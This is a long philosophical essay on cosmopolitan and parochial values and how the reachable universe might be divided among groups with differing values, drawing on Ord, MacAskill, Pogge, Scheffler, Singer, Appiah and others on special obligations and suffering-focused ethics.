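# Cosmopolitan and Parochial Values, and Whether One Future Can Satisfy Both

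## What it means to allocate the future between value systems

Cosmopolitan values give weight to the interests of every being whose life can go well or badly, regardless of its group, place or time. Parochial values give special weight to a particular group, place or way of life, such as a family, a nation, a faith, the human species or Earth. "Parochial" need not be an insult in ethics, though it usually is in ordinary speech, and most people hold values of both kinds. Philosophers have long argued over how a person should divide time and money between the two. A newer question is how everything that a civilisation starting from Earth might one day reach could be divided between them.

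Suppose three groups must decide together how to use the only universe they can reach. The traditionalists want Earth kept as the home their ancestors knew, with its farms, languages and burial grounds, and they have no plans for anywhere else. The suffering-preventers want no being anywhere to suffer, whether human, animal or something that does not yet exist. The expansionists want as many happy lives as possible and would settle every star to create them.

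Some of these wishes are easy to satisfy together. The traditionalists need one planet and its sun, which is a tiny share of what the expansionists want. Other wishes conflict. If traditional farming involves killing animals painfully, the suffering-preventers object to what happens on Earth even though they want none of its land. They also disagree with the expansionists about leaving a galaxy empty, which the suffering-preventers could accept but the expansionists consider a waste. Both the suffering-preventers and the expansionists are cosmopolitan, so not every conflict is between cosmopolitan and parochial values.

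Each group has a value system, which is a ranking of possible futures plus any rules about how people may bring them about. The rules matter because someone can prefer an outcome and still refuse the means. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of a person who thinks carbon offsets make the world better but that buying them is wrong. Similarly, the traditionalists might refuse to sell one burial ground even if the money would restore ten others.

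Value systems also differ over which beings are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. A dog is a moral patient if hurting it is wrong because of what the dog goes through, and not only because its owner minds. Until they settle which beings are moral patients, the expansionists cannot add up happy lives and the suffering-preventers cannot tell where to look for suffering.

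### How much there is to share

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The EA Forum's *Universe's resources* uses the phrase for the physical resources now accessible to humanity, and connects them to the potentially astronomical number of future people, or moral patients generally.

The endowment is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) estimates that light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. They make up less than 5% of the galaxies now visible from Earth. Gravity binds only 54 of them to the Milky Way, in the Local Group, so nearly everything in the endowment is very far away.

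Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives a lower figure, about 4 × 10²⁰ stars within reach of probes from Earth. Real ships might travel much slower than light. The reachable volume grows with the cube of the distance, so Ord estimates that a top speed of one tenth that of light would put only a thousandth as much matter within reach. He adds that 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either. His limits also assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

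None of these corrections changes the proportions much. By Ord's figures, the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and all the stars in the affectable universe (his name for the region that light leaving here now could ever reach) emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. If the traditionalists kept the Sun and everything that orbits it, the expansionists would lose one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight. If the expansionists gave up the whole Milky Way, they would lose about one part in a billion.

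An expansionist who leaves the Sun alone gives up a tiny share of the available resources, but that share could support far more lives than Earth has ever held. Arbital estimates that solar panels surrounding one star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that a human-equivalent existence might need about 10¹⁶, a figure it describes as rough. At that rate, one star could support about 10²⁶ lives, if a life run on a computer counts as a life.

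### Why early decisions may last

MacAskill thinks the decisive choices about distant galaxies could come long before they are settled, which would take billions of years. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would probably speed up technological progress greatly. Minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would then probably be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, each carrying the machinery to build an industrial base on arrival.

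Whoever first settles a star system may be very hard to remove. An attacker would have to move resources across many light years, probably in full view, and its targets could move long before its forces arrived. The defender could surround its system with dust, which wrecks anything travelling near the speed of light, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker had come for. MacAskill concludes that defenders of star systems more likely than not have the advantage, though he is not confident. If he is right, the first allocation could persist indefinitely, whether it was made by "finders keepers", by auction or by some agreed principle. Owners might later sell or give away some of their systems, but the eventual distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

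Human arrangements have never stayed fixed for long, which is a reason to doubt that future ones would. MacAskill replies that past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and met inventions and rivals they had not foreseen. Advanced technology might remove each of those limits. An AGI could enforce a constitution, and copies of the original system, stored in many places, could be used to check that later versions had not drifted. Nobody has built a machine for this purpose, so this remains a forecast, and it supports a serious chance of permanence more than any particular date.

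There is little physical reason to hurry. Ord calculates that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach for good, or one part in 5 billion of the volume. It would take 50 million years to lose 1%. He argues that a delay is worthwhile if it improves the quality of what a civilisation does in each galaxy by even one part in 5 billion. The pressure to decide early therefore comes from the chance that someone else will claim the stars first, and an agreement to wait would relieve it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on how people today might affect the far future, suggests an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space.

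### Owning and ruling

Allocating the future can mean allocating resources, which determines who may use which matter and energy for their own ends, or allocating political power, which determines who makes the rules and for whom. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists the creation of a permanent world government and the allocation of resources beyond Earth as separate events that could fix the future's course. One of its thought experiments changes the allocation of power but not of resources. In it, a strong world government would cut the risk of human extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would also make the future 5% less valuable through lost diversity and authoritarian control. Refusing that government leaves 99% of the expected value, while accepting it leaves 95%.

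The expansionists could own a million galaxies and still not be free to use them as they wish. As MacAskill points out, majority rule lets a majority ban things that a minority values highly, even if the majority doesn't especially value them itself. The suffering-preventers, by contrast, have little use for galaxies of their own. They would ask for a law against cruelty that applies in everyone else's galaxies.

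To keep holding everywhere, such a law would have to be in place, and able to maintain itself, before the expansion of the universe separates the groups of galaxies. By Ord's figures, the Local Group will be cut off from every other group in about 150 billion years, after which nothing done in one group will affect another.

### Citizens of the cosmos

The word "cosmopolitan" goes back to Diogenes of Sinope, a Cynic philosopher of the fourth century BCE. When asked where he came from, he reportedly answered that he was a *kosmopolitēs*, a citizen of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) treats the answer mainly as a denial that he owed Sinope any special service, and finds no sign that he wanted a world state. IAI's *The Cosmopolitan Tradition* draws more from it, because the word "citizen" suggests a politics based on shared humanity.

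From the third century BCE, the Stoics gave the idea positive content by comparing the cosmos to a city. *The cosmic city* (Sedley, 1998) describes this city's law as a natural moral law of right reason that stands above local codes. The early Stoics counted only the wise as citizens, but Roman Stoics later included all human beings, reasoning that all are rational.

Moral cosmopolitanism is a view about whom people owe concern to, while political cosmopolitanism is about institutions. Versions of the moral view differ over whether that concern must be equal. Among political cosmopolitans, Anacharsis Cloots, writing during the French Revolution, wanted to replace every state with a single world republic, while Kant proposed a voluntary league of states with no coercive military power. A person can accept the moral view without accepting either proposal. Calhoun (2017), in *A Cosmopolitanism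 of Connections*, observes that people now use "citizen of the world" less for a political status than for a sense of appreciation and responsibility for the whole world. Cosmopolitan values, as defined at the start, are moral. Someone who holds them might be content with a million small sovereign communities, and a government devoted to one nation might rule the whole planet.

The definition also includes more kinds of beings than the traditional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a community of all human beings as the common core of cosmopolitan views. LessWrong's *Cosmopolitan value* extends the attitude to aliens and other unfamiliar minds, whose lives may be worth valuing before anyone on Earth understands them.

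### What "satisfying both" can mean

The claim that one future could satisfy both sides can mean at least three things, and whether it is true depends a good deal on which.

Allocating the future between value systems might mean that each side gets its best possible future. That requires one future that both sides rank first, which is rare when people care about different things. The traditionalists and the expansionists fall just short of this. The traditionalists' best future leaves the Sun to shine on Earth's fields, while the expansionists' best future uses even the Sun to support more lives.

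A more modest claim is that each side gets nearly its best. MacAskill calls a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, meaning the one humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. Two value systems are resource-compatible if the same total resources can almost fully satisfy both. He imagines one group with fairly common-sense ideals making a utopia of the Milky Way, while another group, which wants the greatest total of well-being, takes every other accessible galaxy. The common-sense group gets almost everything it could want, and the other group gives up one galaxy in 20 billion. The division works because more galaxies would add little for the first group, while the second group values every additional one.

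No such division would be enough for the suffering-preventers, who care about what happens in everyone's share. The 90% threshold also requires a scale that measures how much value each future has, and a value system may only provide a ranking of futures. MacAskill applies the percentage only where it makes sense, and thinks most people's values today probably do not fit such a scale. For these people, "nearly the best" has to depend on their own judgement that what is missing is minor.

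The weakest claim is that each side does better than it would by fighting. This compares a deal with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Suppose two equally strong groups each value resources in direct proportion to the amount they hold, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of everything and leave the rest to the winner. Each side has an even chance of winning 80%, so each expects 40%, and a treaty that splits the resources 45 to 55 is better than war for both. If one side instead had only a 1% chance of winning, it would expect 0.8% from war, so a treaty granting it 1% would still be an improvement, even though it would lose 99% of what it wanted.

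A side that can get nearly its best outcome through a deal may still do better by fighting. If it were certain to win everything without losses, it would do worse by accepting 95%, even though 95% is near-best by any ordinary standard. MacAskill notes that the result of bargaining depends on how power is distributed and on what would happen without a deal (the disagreement point), and both may change over time.

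Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and no party worse off, with each party judging by its own values. The 45 to 55 treaty is a Pareto improvement on war. So is a trade in which the traditionalists give up their claim to a remote galaxy they have no use for and the expansionists make a binding promise to leave Earth alone, provided the expansionists value the galaxy more than Earth.

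Whether a change passes this test depends on the starting point. A treaty that gives the weaker side 1% improves on a war it would almost certainly lose, but not on a peace in which it already holds half. The test also doesn't measure fairness. If the expansionists owned everything, there might be no Pareto improvements left, since they would lose something with each planet they handed over. And the test counts only the parties to the bargain. The traditionalists and the expansionists could both gain by agreeing to fill a new planet with old-fashioned farms, even if the animals on those farms led miserable lives. The deal would pass unless the suffering-preventers were also parties to it.

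## What cosmopolitan values require

Someone with cosmopolitan values believes that everyone's life matters, but that belief doesn't determine how much weight personal loyalties deserve, whether "everyone" includes animals, or what would make one future better than another. For example, people who give priority to preventing suffering and people who want civilization to expand through space both count every being's interests, but they disagree about whether to settle empty galaxies.

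### Pogge's three elements

Thomas Pogge, a philosopher of global justice and poverty, gave the definition that most self-described cosmopolitans accept. Steinhoff, in *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'*, calls it almost canonical and quotes its three elements. Individualism means the ultimate units of concern are persons, while families, tribes, faiths and nations matter only through their members. Universality means every living human being has this status equally. Generality means everyone must recognise this status, so a person in Peru is a unit of concern for Norwegians as well as for other Peruvians.

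Each element excludes a familiar view. People who want a language to survive for its own sake, even if all its speakers would happily switch to another, reject individualism. A king who cares more about his nobles than his peasants rejects universality. Someone could accept both elements and still reject generality by holding that foreigners matter as much as anyone else but are only their own governments' responsibility.

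In his chapter *Cosmopolitanism*, Pogge divides universality into two requirements. A cosmopolitan must count every human being, and must count them symmetrically. Economists call this symmetry the anonymity condition. If a thousand people lose their homes, the assessment doesn't depend on which thousand they are. An EA Forum post on cosmopolitanism credits the philosopher Richard Chappell with a test of this symmetry, which is to ask whether we would still consider a war's civilian casualties proportionate if the civilians had a different nationality.

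Taken literally, Pogge's definition seems to require each person to care equally about every other. Steinhoff calls that absurd, since nobody owes the same concern to his sister and to a man who attacked her. Pogge rejects it too, writing in a note to the definition that one can think the flourishing of all children equally important and still show greater concern for one's own. Steinhoff replies that concern is always somebody's concern, so a definition that makes everyone an equal object of concern for everyone rules out this exception. He accepts that all children can have equal worth even though parents favour their own. If "equally" refers to worth, the definition avoids this objection but gives parents much less guidance about what to do.

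Pogge's own solution is to demand impartiality only when people design or run shared institutions. A mother may put her children first when she chooses where to live, but not when she votes on the rules for schools. In *The Ethics of Identity*, Appiah (2005) likewise treats moral equality as an ideal for politics and not for personal life.

Steinhoff doubts that people must drop their loyalties whenever they vote. He imagines an international vote on three health-care schemes for children. Two would save slightly more children overall, but only the third would save the voter's own child. He thinks that if she may rescue her child from drowning instead of two other children, she may also vote for the third scheme.

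This dispute matters for dividing up the future, because an agreement on who gets which galaxies would be a shared institution. By Pogge's standard, the traditionalists could live by their loyalties on Earth but would have to set them aside when negotiating that agreement. By Steinhoff's, they could at least bargain on behalf of their own children.

### Strict and moderate cosmopolitans

Suppose you have one dose of a medicine. Your friend needs it, but a stranger needs it more. *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* (Abizadeh and Gilabert 2006) uses a similar case to examine the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's distinction between strict and moderate cosmopolitanism. Strict cosmopolitans (Scheffler calls them "extreme") think the friendship gives you no independent reason to prefer your friend. They think it matters only if looking after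 friends is a good way of helping people in general. Moderate cosmopolitans think the friendship is a reason in itself, though a stranger's greater need can outweigh it.

Strict cosmopolitans can still approve of a lot of favouritism. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that special duties are a way of assigning everyone's general duties to particular people. Children, for instance, tend to do better with the devoted love of a few adults than with the impartial concern of billions. As Pogge points out, this approval is half-hearted and could lapse. If some other way of raising children turned out to serve the world better, strict cosmopolitans would have to prefer it. Their support for leaving Earth to the traditionalists would likewise last only while the arrangement was good for everyone, considered impartially. Moderate cosmopolitans could also give weight to the traditionalists'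 bonds with one another in their own right.

Scheffler thinks many philosophers have accepted a false choice he calls "Nussbaum's dilemma", after Martha Nussbaum. It holds that favouring your friends must either be an effective way of doing good for humanity or imply that your friends are worth more than other people. A moderate cosmopolitan rejects both options, holding that friends and strangers have equal worth but that your relationship with your friends gives you reason to favour them. Scheffler concludes that equality and loyalty are in tension, and that people should look for a reasonable accommodation between them.

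Abizadeh and Gilabert deny that loyalty conflicts with equality itself. They argue that an abusive relationship creates no special responsibilities, because relationships are valuable only as part of the well-being of the people in them. That well-being matters because persons matter equally, so special duties derive from equality and can conflict only with other duties that derive from it. They may be right about where the duties come from, but that doesn't settle who should get the medicine when those duties conflict.

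A position between strict and moderate cosmopolitanism allows special duties to family and friends but not to fellow citizens. Scheffler remarks that the moderate view can sound like a platitude and the strict one too implausible to take seriously. The objection that strict impartiality demands too much of people is part of the case for partiality.

### From all humans to all sentient beings

Pogge's definition covers only human beings. The EA Forum post deliberately does the same, because its author wanted a word for concern about foreigners that took no side on animals or future generations. Peter Singer's argument for a wider scope is the best known, and it starts from a belief that most cosmopolitans already hold.

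1. Human beings are moral equals, although they differ in intelligence, strength, character and every other measurable trait.
2. What justifies treating them as equals is therefore a moral principle and not a fact about their abilities. The principle is that we should give equal weight to the like interests of all those our actions affect.
3. A being must be able to suffer or enjoy things in order to have interests, and any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
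4. Many animals can suffer.
5. The principle gives us no licence to discount an interest because its owner is less intelligent or belongs to another species.

Cosmopolitan values require that an animal's suffering count as much as a human's similar suffering. In *Equality for Animals?*, Singer argues for this as a matter of consistency, because the principle that supports human equality cannot be limited to humans.

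A critic might still try to limit it by granting equal weight only to the interests of rational beings. But as Jeremy Bentham observed in 1789, a grown horse or dog is far more rational than a newborn baby, so a test of rationality would exclude the baby first. Critics who want to include all humans and exclude all animals must instead argue that belonging to the human species matters in itself, which is a separate debate.

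Equal consideration allows for different treatment. A pig has no interest in voting, so denying it a vote does not wrong it. Different animals can also have different interests. The same cage might be worse for a creature that can dread the next day, or it might be worse for one that cannot understand that the confinement will end, and any comparison between them will be rough.

Cosmopolitans who count only humans could leave the traditionalists' farms alone, provided the farmers treated each other decently, but those who count all sentient beings could not ignore how the animals live. They would also have to revise Pogge's generality, because a hen can be a unit of concern for everyone but cannot show concern itself. Much of the suffering of wild animals comes from hunger, disease and predators, with no wrongdoer involved. They must therefore decide whether they object to cruelty or to suffering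 whatever its cause, a question that rarely arises among humans.

### A floor, a fair distribution and the greatest total

People who agree on which beings count morally can still want different things for them. Some want no being to suffer severely, some want a fair distribution of whatever there is, and others want the greatest total good. For example, a settlement of 1,000 people could become much richer by mining a mineral, but the work is agonising. Each life gets a score, where zero means neither good nor bad overall. The settlers can choose between three plans.

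| Plan | How people live | Worst life | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mine | Nobody suffers severely. 500 landowners live at 60 and 500 tenants at 10. | 10 | 35,000 |
| Shared mine | Everyone spends one terrible month in the mine and has a life worth 50 overall. | 50 | 50,000 |
| Permanent miners | Ten people spend their lives in the mine, at −100. The other 990 live at 80. | −100 | 78,200 |

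People who insist on the floor must reject the mine, since every other plan makes someone suffer severely. People who care most about fair distribution would share the work, because that makes everyone equally well off and leaves the worst-off person better off than any other plan would. People who want the greatest total would let ten miners live in misery, because the other 990 people together gain far more than the miners lose.

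The choice also depends on how each group defines its aim. If the floor applied to whole lives rather than single months, the shared mine would pass. People who want the greatest total might not be satisfied with 1,000 settlers. If the settlement could support 2,000 people at 40 each, the total would be 80,000, more than under any of the three plans, even though most people would be worse off than under the shared mine.

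Pogge combines two of these aims. He holds that any institution should be designed mainly to give all human beings secure access to the things they have a human right to, such as food, safety and basic education. A preference for more equal distributions comes second. He also suggests giving more weight to harms that institutions require or authorise than to harms they fail to prevent. By that standard, a law that sends ten people to the mine is worse than a failure to rescue ten people from a cave-in.

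A floor leaves people much more freedom than a maximum does. Pogge warns that if everything has to serve a single goal as well as possible, then families, friendships, music, sport and cooking should all be adjusted to serve it best, an implication he calls "rather totalitarian". If the goal is a threshold that the world can comfortably reach, many ways of life are compatible with it. The traditionalists could therefore live alongside cosmopolitans who want a floor, as long as they stayed above it. Cosmopolitans who want the greatest total would always want to use the traditionalists' planet to increase it.

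This freedom comes only once everyone is above the floor. Pogge notes that affluent parents today could do more for children's basic rights by helping poor families than by devoting themselves to their own. He also worries that a floor may be too modest. Even if everyone's rights were secure, the gap between rich and poor could keep growing without limit, and he doubts that we could accept such a world as fully just.

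### Putting suffering first

Some cosmopolitans think that preventing severe suffering should take priority over every other way of doing good, which ethicists call a suffering-focused view. Vinding argues in *A convergence of moral motivations* that if intense suffering is worth avoiding for him, consistency makes it worth avoiding for everyone. The same reasoning applies to happiness, so equal consideration of interests is not enough to show that suffering comes first without a further argument.

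One such argument starts from a pair of common judgements about having children. If a couple knew any child of theirs would live in constant agony, they would have a strong reason not to have one. But most people would not say the couple had a duty to have a child they knew would be happy. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. Applied to space, it suggests that filling a galaxy with miserable beings would be terrible, while leaving it empty would be no loss to anyone, since nobody would be there to miss the happiness.

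The asymmetry is hard to explain, because if a child's future misery counts against creating it, its future happiness ought to count in favour. It does not seem enough to reply that a miserable child could complain about having been born while a child who never exists cannot complain about missing out, since a child whose misery we prevent by not creating it cannot thank us either. And if happiness counted for nothing, it would be wrong to have any child at all, because every life contains some pain.

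Defenders of the asymmetry can avoid that result by saying that happiness can cancel out pain within a life but never gives a reason to create a life. But suppose a galaxy could hold either people whose lives are barely worth living or entirely different people who would be blissfully happy. If neither group would have any uncancelled pain, this version of the asymmetry gives no reason to choose the blissful group, which seems wrong.

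Another view holds that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering. Vinding describes his reaction to the worst cases as "game over", a clear sense that nothing is more important than preventing such horrors. His essay explains what moves him and doesn't try to prove that he is right. A related argument is that when one person is tortured and a million others enjoy themselves, the victim gets none of the enjoyment, so the million's combined pleasure does nothing to compensate the victim.

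Critics can challenge this by lowering the suffering in small steps. An hour of the worst torture seems no worse than an enormous number of hours of very slightly milder torture, and each of those hours seems no worse than an enormous number of slightly milder ones. After enough steps, the comparison reaches mild headaches, and a sufficiently vast number of headaches then outweighs the torture. To avoid this conclusion, defenders must say that at some step no number of hours can make up for a barely noticeable difference in intensity. Some accept this and place that step where the pain becomes unbearable.

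Ordinary behaviour also counts against the claim that no amount of enjoyment could outweigh extreme suffering. People drive to concerts for fun, although each trip carries a tiny chance of an agonising death. If the claim were true, the trip should look like a mistake. A defender can answer that drivers don't vividly imagine the crash, and that accepting a risk for yourself differs from imposing one on someone else. Vinding adds that our sympathy practically breaks down in the face of the most extreme suffering. If it does, our feelings are a poor guide to how bad such suffering is, which makes it hard to trust either the driver's calm or the sense that nothing else matters.

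The most serious objection to counting only suffering is that a painless end to all sentient life would then be the best available future. People who hold this view could adopt a rule against killing, but they would still have to regard a natural disaster that instantly killed everyone as a good outcome. To avoid this conclusion, they must give some weight to the good things in life. They could still give priority to preventing extreme suffering, but they would need to say how much happiness they would give up to prevent a given amount of it.

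### Openness to unfamiliar ways of life

So far "cosmopolitan" has referred to a view about whose interests count. In *Conceptions of Cosmopolitanism*, Scheffler separates this strand, which is chiefly about justice, from another about culture and the self. A cosmopolitan in the cultural sense is open to unfamiliar ways of life. Someone can be cosmopolitan in one sense but not the other, as when a missionary works for the welfare of strangers while hoping that they will all come to live as he does.

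Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, extends this openness to aliens and other unfamiliar minds in his LessWrong entry. He bases this on history, in which people have repeatedly found good things in others' customs that had first seemed repugnant or baffling. By the same reasoning, a galaxy that seems bizarre to us now might prove to be worth as much as our own once we understood it.

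Yudkowsky argues that cosmopolitan values don't require letting AI systems build whatever civilisation they like. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Given the cosmic endowment, it would turn the stars and planets into paperclips. Openness means expecting that strange beings may have good lives that we don't yet know how to appreciate, but the maximiser's universe would contain no such lives. Someone who fully understood that universe would find nothing of value that we had missed, and would be as horrified as Yudkowsky is. He therefore says that he and his critics care equally widely but disagree about what the maximiser would do with the universe.

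He thinks the same would be true of most possible goals. An agent with randomly chosen goals would achieve less than a tiny fraction of the cosmic endowment's potential value, even as judged by someone who understood it completely and tried to be as broad-minded as possible.

The paperclip example shows that openness and approval are different. An open person waits to understand something before condemning it, but can still condemn it afterwards. But the disagreement is sometimes about more than predictions. Someone who thinks it good in itself when any agent gets what it wants would see some value in the maximiser's success, however well they understood the paperclips. The example also assumes that no conscious beings are involved. If the maximiser ran its factories with conscious workers, a cosmopolitan would have to ask how their lives were going before judging the result.

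Kwame Anthony Appiah puts a similar limit on openness towards human cultures. He hopes that different societies will embody different values, but says these have to be "values worth living by" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Thinking globally, acting locally*). He told Yates (2009), in *Making Sense of Cosmopolitanism*, that a cosmopolitan rejects any denial that some group of people deserves concern. He would argue with Saudi friends about their country's ban on women driving (then still in force) and support groups working to end it. If people were committing genocide, he would stop talking and try to prevent it. He calls cosmopolitanism the name "not of the solution but of the challenge" (quoted in The American Interest, 2007), because he accepts that universal concern and respect for difference sometimes clash.

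### Is cosmopolitanism itself a local view?

If cosmopolitans decide which values are worth living by, their critics can ask where they got their standards. The critics suspect that cosmopolitans have mistaken the customs of one culture, roughly that of educated Western liberals, for everyone's. History gives this some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many Romans found it easy to identify the city of the whole world with Rome, and that Kant defended European colonialism until the mid-1790s. It answers that such thinkers were not cosmopolitan enough, since the idea of world citizenship exposes their prejudices. That is a fair defence of the ideal, but it doesn't show that today's cosmopolitans have got rid of their own prejudices.

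Appiah told Yates that it is a mistake to think of cosmopolitans as "a bunch of elite westerners". He concedes that the people who represented non-Western countries when the UN Charter was written mostly had Western training. Since then, he says, women's groups in places such as Ghana and Indonesia have adopted the language of human rights and use it against their own governments. Governments that torture rarely defend it, and look for ways to define what they do as something else. He adds that a cosmopolitan may hope that everyone will one day live the same way, provided they all come to see it as the best way and nobody forces it on them. Appiah doesn't think there is one best way.

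The women's groups are better evidence than the governments. A government may deny torturing people because it fears sanctions from powerful states, whatever it privately believes. People who claim rights against their own rulers have less reason to defer to foreigners. In *Cosmopolitanism and the deeply religious*, Merry and de Ruyter (2009) also say that the people most likely to invoke human rights are those who suffer oppression and those who speak for them.

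But these examples support some cosmopolitan standards better than others. A critic quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *Pulling Liberal Rabbits out of Cosmopolitan Hats* agrees that torture and genocide are evils for all human beings, whatever they believe. He objects that Appiah moves from these universal evils to the universality of liberal values, which is a much larger claim. Merry and de Ruyter, for example, want every community to let its members leave. Someone could condemn torture everywhere and still think that a religious order or a clan may hold its members to lifelong obligations. A minimum standard against severe suffering is therefore easier to defend across cultures than a full list of liberal freedoms. Buddhists and Jains have taught concern for animals for more than two thousand years, so it isn't a recent Western idea either.

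Wong (2024) argues in *Further Reflections on Cosmopolitanism's Uneasy Relationship with Pluralism* that cosmopolitans such as Appiah and Nussbaum are too quick to assume they already have the values the world can agree on. Drawing on Confucian and Daoist thought, he wants them to seek constructive relationships with people who continue to disagree with them, and to learn how those people came to their views. He retells a story from the *Zhuangzi*, an early Daoist text, in which a ruler welcomes a seabird with fine meat and court music, and the terrified bird dies within three days. The ruler was generous, but he gave the bird what he would have wanted himself. Anyone who tries to design a good future for other beings could make the same mistake, though calling it a mistake assumes that what happens to the bird matters.

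## The case for favouring one's own people

Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and many feel something similar about their country or religion. In *Families, Nations and Strangers*, Scheffler (1994) says people may also feel special duties to neighbours, fellow union members and even fellow gang members. He suggests that almost any group can seem to create duties if it matters enough to its members. That would explain why a woman sure of her duties to her family may be baffled by a gang member's sense of duty to his gang.

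These loyalties require different things from the future. A father loyal to his daughter wants her to do well and may not care which planet she lives on. A nation needs members, institutions and usually a territory. A faith may need one particular place, such as the hill where its founder is buried, and believers might refuse to trade it for a whole galaxy. A way of life such as reindeer herding could in principle continue on another world, but only as long as people keep choosing it. The traditionalists probably have all of these loyalties. Giving special weight to the human species is also parochial, though it rests partly on separate arguments.

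### "Because it is mine" and "because it is best"

During the First World War, Max Weber supported Germany as the champion of *Kultur*, and Émile Durkheim supported France as the champion of civilisation. In his 1984 lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that neither reason is patriotic. A French patriot supports France because it is her own country, but if France really was the champion of civilisation, a Brazilian had as much reason to support it as a Frenchman did.

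The patriot's reason is agent-relative, meaning it refers back to the person who has it. Durkheim's reason is agent-neutral, since anyone could share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* illustrates the difference with Peter, who could buy Mary a dinner she would enjoy. Her enjoyment gives him a reason to buy it, and gives Paul the same reason if he can afford it too. But Peter is also Mary's friend, which gives him a second reason that Paul lacks.

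Unlike friendship, living near someone, or on the same planet, is not a special tie in itself. Someone standing on a riverbank has a duty to help a drowning man because she can reach him, and a person miles away who could launch a rescue machine by pressing a button would have the same duty.

People can favour something because it is theirs or because they think it is best for everyone. Two mothers who each want their own child to have the last seat in a lifeboat don't have to disagree about anything, and each can understand the other's reason. But two missionaries who each believe theirs is the only true faith do disagree, and at most one of them is right. The distinction also affects how much of the universe people want. If the traditionalists love their farms because the farms are theirs, they have no reason to want farms in other galaxies, but if they think farming is the best life for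 anyone, they have a reason to spread it everywhere and one planet would not satisfy them.

### Relationships as reasons

Suppose your house is on fire and you can save either your mother or a guest who has done great good for humanity. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, traces the story to William Godwin, who chose the guest in 1793 and asked, "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'"? Scheffler's argument for counting the relationship itself as a reason has two premises and a conclusion:

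1. We have good reason to value some of our relationships for their own sake, and not only as a means to something else.
2. Part of valuing a relationship in this way is seeing it as a source of special duties.
3. We therefore have good reason to see ourselves as having special duties.

The second premise is plausible, because someone who never treated his friends' needs as reasons to help them would hardly value their friendship. But the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because it is only about how we should see ourselves. In the 1994 lecture, Scheffler raises a similar doubt about a related argument, which is that a shared belief in special duties might make close relationships possible and still be false.

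The argument also needs a limit on which relationships count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of neighbours who start a reading group and declare everyone on the west side of town a member. A resident who would enjoy the group has some reason to value belonging to it, but she hardly breaks a duty by staying at home.

In *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?*, Kolodny (2010) asks which relationships justify favouritism and why. He begins with single encounters. If a stranger once pulled you out of a river, you have reason to be grateful to her in particular. Few people find this mysterious. A friendship is a long shared history of encounters, which gives friends similar reasons on a larger scale. The residents who have never attended the reading group have no such history with its members. A critic could still ask why a hundred kindnesses from one friend should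 matter differently from one kindness each from a hundred strangers.

Scheffler describes two objections to special duties of this kind. One, the voluntarist objection, is made on behalf of the people who would bear the duties. They never chose their parents or their country, so why should either bind them? But children and siblings are among the clearest examples of people with special duties to one another, and none of them chose the relationship. Scanlon, in *Ideas of Identity*, likewise holds that his reasons for special concern about friends and family don't all come from plans he has adopted, and that what those people expect of him explains some of these reasons.

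The distributive objection is that special duties within a group can be unfair to outsiders. Suppose Ann and Ben join a group whose members must put one another first, and Carl is not a member. Ann and Ben now have stronger claims on each other than Carl has on either of them, although he owes them as much as he did before. If they were already richer than Carl, their new duties add to their advantage. Carl could form a group with other poor people, but then the rich and the poor would each put their own group first.

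This is a good reason to limit what the rich may keep for one another, but a weaker reason to deny that Ann owes Ben anything special, because a government could tax them both for Carl's benefit without ending their friendship.

### One thought too many

Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. An impartial theorist might allow him to save her because everyone may save their own spouse in such situations. Williams thought that a husband who needed this justification would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his only thought would be that she was his wife. His broader point was that people's deepest attachments give them their reasons to go on living, so it makes little sense for morality to demand that they set those attachments aside whenever the world would gain.

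Peter Railton answers for consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best results. He argues that a person who wants the best results for everyone has good reason to become a devoted husband, who doesn't calculate which act would do the most good. Such a husband will sometimes save his wife when saving a stranger would have done slightly more good. Railton's view implies that he then acts wrongly, even if nobody should blame him. The view is consistent, but most people are reluctant to see love as a regular source of wrongdoing.

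Williams's example is more convincing as an account of how a good husband thinks than of what makes his choice right. A man could save his wife without hesitating and still wonder years later whether he had been entitled to. Goodin adds that this kind of argument applies most strongly to personal ties, and only very weakly, if at all, to people who merely share a nationality or race.

### Limits on sacrifice

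A duty to always produce the best outcome for everyone would leave people almost no free time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that spending an evening watching television would be wrong if you could have done more good at a food bank, and volunteering at the food bank would be wrong if you could have done more by delivering medical aid in Africa. Philosophers call this the demandingness objection.

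Scheffler responded in a 1982 book by proposing a personal prerogative, which lets people give their own interests more weight than other people's, perhaps up to ten times as much. You could keep something worth one unit to you if giving it up would bring others nine units, but not if it would bring them eleven. In its simplest form, the prerogative is only a permission, so someone who gives everything away does nothing wrong. It can also cover the interests of people close to you, though many would say that saving your own child is a duty.

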